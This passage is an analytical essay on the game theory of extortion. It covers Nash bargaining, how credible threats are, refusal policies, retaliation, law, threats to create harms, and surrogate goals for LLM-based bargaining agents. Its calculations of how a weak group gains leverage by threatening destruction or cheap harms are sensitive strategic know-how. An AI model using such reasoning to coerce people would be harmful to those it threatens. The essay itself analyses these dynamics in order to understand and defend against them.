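In a variation from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob has a weaker button, which costs Alice $2,000 and himself $1,000. If he is certain to press it after an attack, the effect is the same as if Alice's button cost her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. By Nash's method her gain is then (11,000 − 2,500)/2 = $4,250, only $500 less than before. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers Bob's button much more useful than this $500 difference suggests, because Alice now has five times as much to lose if she attacks. The two conclusions differ because Nash's method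 assumes that Alice is already committed to attacking if Bob refuses. If she is still deciding whether to risk it, the extra $2,000 could easily stop her.

### A group with one percent of everything

A threatener may be much poorer than its victims and have to pay for the attack out of its own small resources. Suppose a group owns 1 percent of all resources, and everyone else, acting together, owns the other 99 percent. The group can destroy r units of the others' resources for each unit it spends, and it threatens to spend everything. If talks fail, the group has nothing left and the others have 99 − r. Nash's method then gives the group

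(100 − (99 − r))/2 = (1 + r)/2

percent of everything, as long as r is between 1 and 99.

| Units destroyed per unit spent | Destruction ratio | Group's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 10.5 percent |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 percent |
| 1 or less | 1 or more | 1 percent |

The destruction ratio is 1/r if the resources are worth what they cost to build, and it must include the cost of getting past the defences. The last row shows how defence caps leverage. Once destroying things costs as much as they are worth, the group would lose at least as much as its victims by carrying out the threat, so it gains nothing by making it. Defenders can therefore remove the leverage by making attacks expensive enough, even if attacks remain possible.

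Defence also takes resources. In the model, a defence that reduces r from 20 to 2 saves the others 9 percent of all resources, so they should be willing to spend up to that much on it. Without the threat they might have spent those resources on something they enjoyed, so the threat leaves them worse off even if the defence is perfect.

These results assume that the others neither retaliate nor strike first. If they can also destroy 20 units for each unit they use, and can act before the group does, they can wipe out its 1 percent by using 0.05 percent. The same method then leaves the group with about 0.5 percent. When destruction takes few resources, it can therefore help the strong take from the weak. Retaliating afterwards is less useful, because a group that has used everything in its attack has no resources left to lose.

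The model also treats everyone else as a single player. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's method to any number of players, and their rules give identical players equal shares. If 100 equal groups all had the same power to destroy one another, each would keep 1 percent, however cheap destruction was. Talks could also fail between many more pairs of groups.

Raising r above 99 adds very little to the group's share, because at that point the group can already destroy everything the others own and ends up with about half of all resources. By this arithmetic, a group with 1 percent of resources could get about 50 percent even by threatening to use a weapon that would destroy the group too, since it has so little to lose. In reality, hardly anyone would believe that it meant to use the weapon.

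### Would she press it?

If Bob refuses to pay, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing. If she cares only about money and will never meet anyone else like Bob, she won't press it. If Bob knows this, he won't pay.

Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, explain that players in Nash's cooperative games can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. His method therefore doesn't address whether players would choose to carry out their threats. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, also analysed a version without commitment and reached different results.

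Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which this assumption changes the outcome. If two players compete, the first gets 1 and the second gets 5, but the first can choose to reduce both payoffs to 0. If the first player can't commit to doing that, nobody would believe the threat, so the payoffs stay at 1 and 5. Nash's method treats the threat as credible and gives each player 3. If carrying out the threat would leave the first player with -1 instead of 0, the split becomes 2.5 and 3.5.

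The price of destruction may matter more to whether Bob believes Alice's threat than it does in the formula. Suppose pressing the button would frighten later victims into paying Alice an extra $100. She would then press a $5 button but not a $500 one. Lowering the price from $500 to $5 adds less than $250 to her gain if Bob already believes she would press it, but it could add thousands if the lower price is what convinces him.

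Threats to defend one's home are usually easier to believe than threats to ruin somebody else's for money. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats are inherently persuasive, while others are bound to look like bluffs. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had first calculated whether it was worth it, whereas going to war over the attack on Poland was a more deliberate choice.

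Repeated bargaining can make threats more believable. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) model two players who keep interacting until they agree. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type who never backs down, and a rational player can pretend to be one. A player can secure almost the share that Nash's method gives by demanding that share, refusing anything less, and carrying out the threat while waiting. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce likewise find enforcement much less of a problem in repeated play than in Nash's original game.

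This fits a strike or a blockade, which does a little more harm each day until one side gives in. It doesn't fit Alice's button well, because one press leaves Bob with nothing to pay with. She would do better with a button that destroyed $100 a day. A weapon that ruins a planet in one strike has the same drawback unless its owner can first demonstrate it on something smaller.

Bob also needs a reason to think that paying will stop the threats. Alice still has her button after he pays, and she is richer. The model relies on a binding contract to stop her from threatening him again. Without one, Bob may prefer to keep his money and risk her pressing the button.

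### Refusing to pay

If Bob could convince everyone that he never pays, threatening him would be pointless. He doesn't need any guards for this.

Suppose Alice presses the button with probability p when Bob refuses. Refusing then costs him p × $10,000 on average, so he should refuse a single demand for $1,000 if p is below 10 percent. But paying may attract more demands. If he expects four more of the same size, giving in costs him $5,000 in total, so he should refuse if p is below 50 percent.

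But Alice can also commit herself. If she arranges for the button to be pressed automatically unless Bob pays, and he has already sworn never to pay, they both lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the extreme case of two players who can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. Alice might foresee a refusal and not bother to threaten, but it is just as plausible that Bob foresees her commitment and pays. According to the essay, this problem has no obvious solution, and it is unclear whether better prediction helps the threatener or the victim.

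A refusal policy is also painful to keep. When terrorists threaten to kill a captured journalist, refusing may protect future travellers but do nothing for that journalist. The essay reports that all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain have stuck to it. Anyone known to give way under enough pressure loses much of the policy's benefit.

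Even so, a reputation for firmness can help a target without deterring every threat. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* emphasises the size of the demand, and argues that coercion is more likely to succeed when the threatener believes the target is highly resolved. This is probably because the threatener then demands less. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that victims give up much.

Several threateners at once could cause more trouble, since they might outbid each other with ever larger threats and Bob couldn't pay them all. *Factors of extortion scenarios* questions whether this would work well for the threateners, because paying would become so expensive that a general policy of refusal would look better. But until everyone has learned that, somebody may carry out a threat.

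### Retaliation and law

Bob's threat to retaliate has the same credibility problem as the original threat, since hitting back doesn't return what he lost. But people who have been hurt often want revenge even when it harms them too, which makes their threats easier to believe. Bob can also join an alliance that promises to punish anyone who attacks a member.

Members of such alliances are tempted to leave retaliation to others. Suppose Alice's button would take $1,000 from each of ten people. If they coordinate well, she faces retaliation from all ten for whatever she demands from any one of them, but if they don't, each may hope the others will pay enough to satisfy her. Preparing to retaliate can also look just like preparing to attack, and a mistaken or excessive response could start the conflict everyone wanted to avoid.

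If someone threatens something that many powerful people value, those people will probably unite against the threat. They might not unite to protect something that only a few people care about, unless they object to extortion itself. People with unusual values therefore have good reason to support a general rule against threats.

The law makes that rule enforceable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Special Considerations in Proving a Threat* notes that most courts don't require proof that the defendant meant to carry out the threat. A penalty for making the threat changes Alice's calculation more than a more expensive button would, because she pays the $500 only if Bob refuses but can be penalised even if he pays. An expected penalty above $4,750 would wipe out her gain.

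Most people have some reason to support such laws in advance, because carrying out a threat usually leaves both sides worse off and few can be sure they will never be victims. A group that expects always to be the one making threats has no such reason. The law also needs an enforcer with enough power to punish those who make threats and enough restraint not to use that power for extortion. In the preface that Isegoria reprints, Schelling notes that people have used the law itself for extortion, by threatening lawsuits, since the early days of Athens.

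Conscience may restrain more people than the police do. *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* criticises using the Kalais' solution automatically because it encourages players to invent ever nastier threats. In a comment, Vanessa Kosoy replied that people dislike this feature because of empathy and morality, and that empathy is part of what a player wants. If Alice cares about Bob, hurting him also makes her worse off in a way that the $500 leaves out. This is a good reply for people who care about their victims, but it doesn't cover those who don't, and they will make the most dangerous threats.

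### Harm made at home

In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Alice threatens to mistreat animals on her own land. Bob can't prevent this by guarding his own property. To stop her by force, he would have to attack. Where defence is much stronger than attack, as it may be between galaxies, the same advantage that protects Bob's property would also protect the land where Alice keeps the animals.

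The 1 percent calculation applies here, except that r is now the amount of resources the others would give up to prevent the harm that one unit of spending can cause. If bad things cost as much to make as the goods that would outweigh them, r is 1 and whoever makes the threat gains nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that some bad things cost much less.

| Harm per unit spent (r) | Group's share after threatening to destroy goods | Group's share after threatening to make bads |
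|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 20 | 10.5 percent | 10.5 percent |
| 100 | about 50 percent | 50.5 percent |
| 199 | about 50 percent | 100 percent |

The last row differs because the group can't destroy more than the others own, but there is no such limit on the harm it can create. In the model, a group that starts with 1 percent could take everything from people whose hatred of what it might do is strong enough. Better defences would lower r in the middle column but not in the last column.

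Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in their Forethought essay that a threatener generally gets more leverage for the same cost by threatening to cause harm than by threatening to destroy or withhold enough good to compensate for that harm. This claim is doubtful for unguarded goods, because few harms are cheaper to cause than burning down an unguarded house. It is more plausible if defence is strong and most goods are expensive to destroy.

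The loss also depends heavily on the victims' values. Suppose groups spend 1 percent of resources on carrying out the worst threats. If the victims weigh bads and goods equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, 1 from the goods those resources could have produced and 1 from the harm. If they weigh bads 100 times as much, the harm outweighs all the good the other 99 percent can produce, making the future worse than nothing.

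Somebody who cares only about their own family and property isn't vulnerable to this kind of threat, because a threatener would have to get past their defences to hurt them. But somebody who cares about suffering everywhere can be threatened this way wherever another group has resources. They could try to hide what they care about, but this would make it harder to find allies or trade with people who want different things.

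Distance gives some protection against threats. If Alice lives in another galaxy, her demand could take millions of years to arrive, and Bob may have no way to check whether she has carried out her threat or kept her promise not to. She may also doubt that she will ever receive his payment. These problems are much smaller between neighbours.

Advanced civilisations may also find it easier than Alice with her button to make credible threats. In his summary for Forethought, MacAskill notes that some groups could make binding commitments, or alter their own minds, so that they would actually produce what others regard as bad unless those others met their demands.

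Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't confident that law would reliably stop such threats. Existing laws ban many kinds of extortion, often because the threatened act is itself a crime or would harm the victim. But if mistreating the animals is legal, "pay me or I'll open a farm" looks very much like "pay me and I won't open the farm I was planning". In the second case, the payer is buying something he wants, much as when one hot-dog vendor pays another to stay away from a beach.

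To tell the two apart, a court would have to know what Alice would have done if Bob hadn't existed. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests a similar test, which compares her action with what she would do if she were simply pursuing her own interests. But Alice may be the only one who knows that, and she has a strong reason to lie. The law could avoid the question by banning the mistreatment, whatever her motive. However, people who see nothing wrong with the mistreatment would have to accept the ban, and different groups might want to ban each other's favourite activities. Moorhouse and MacAskill say it isn't obvious that a legal system able to prevent these threats would be both stable and acceptable to all sides.

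Another approach tries to make carried-out threats harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) discusses it for AI agents built on language models. The owner gives the agent a surrogate goal, such as preventing some harmless event, and has the agent give that goal as much weight as protecting what it really has to protect. A threatener can then threaten to cause the harmless event instead. If talks fail and the threatener carries out the threat, nobody suffers.

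A threatener has less reason to resist a surrogate goal than a commitment never to pay, because the surrogate goal doesn't leave it worse off. But for this to work, the threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the harmless event, and choose to threaten that instead of the real target. The agent would also still pay as much as before, so a surrogate goal can limit the damage from failed bargaining but doesn't reduce the threatener's leverage.
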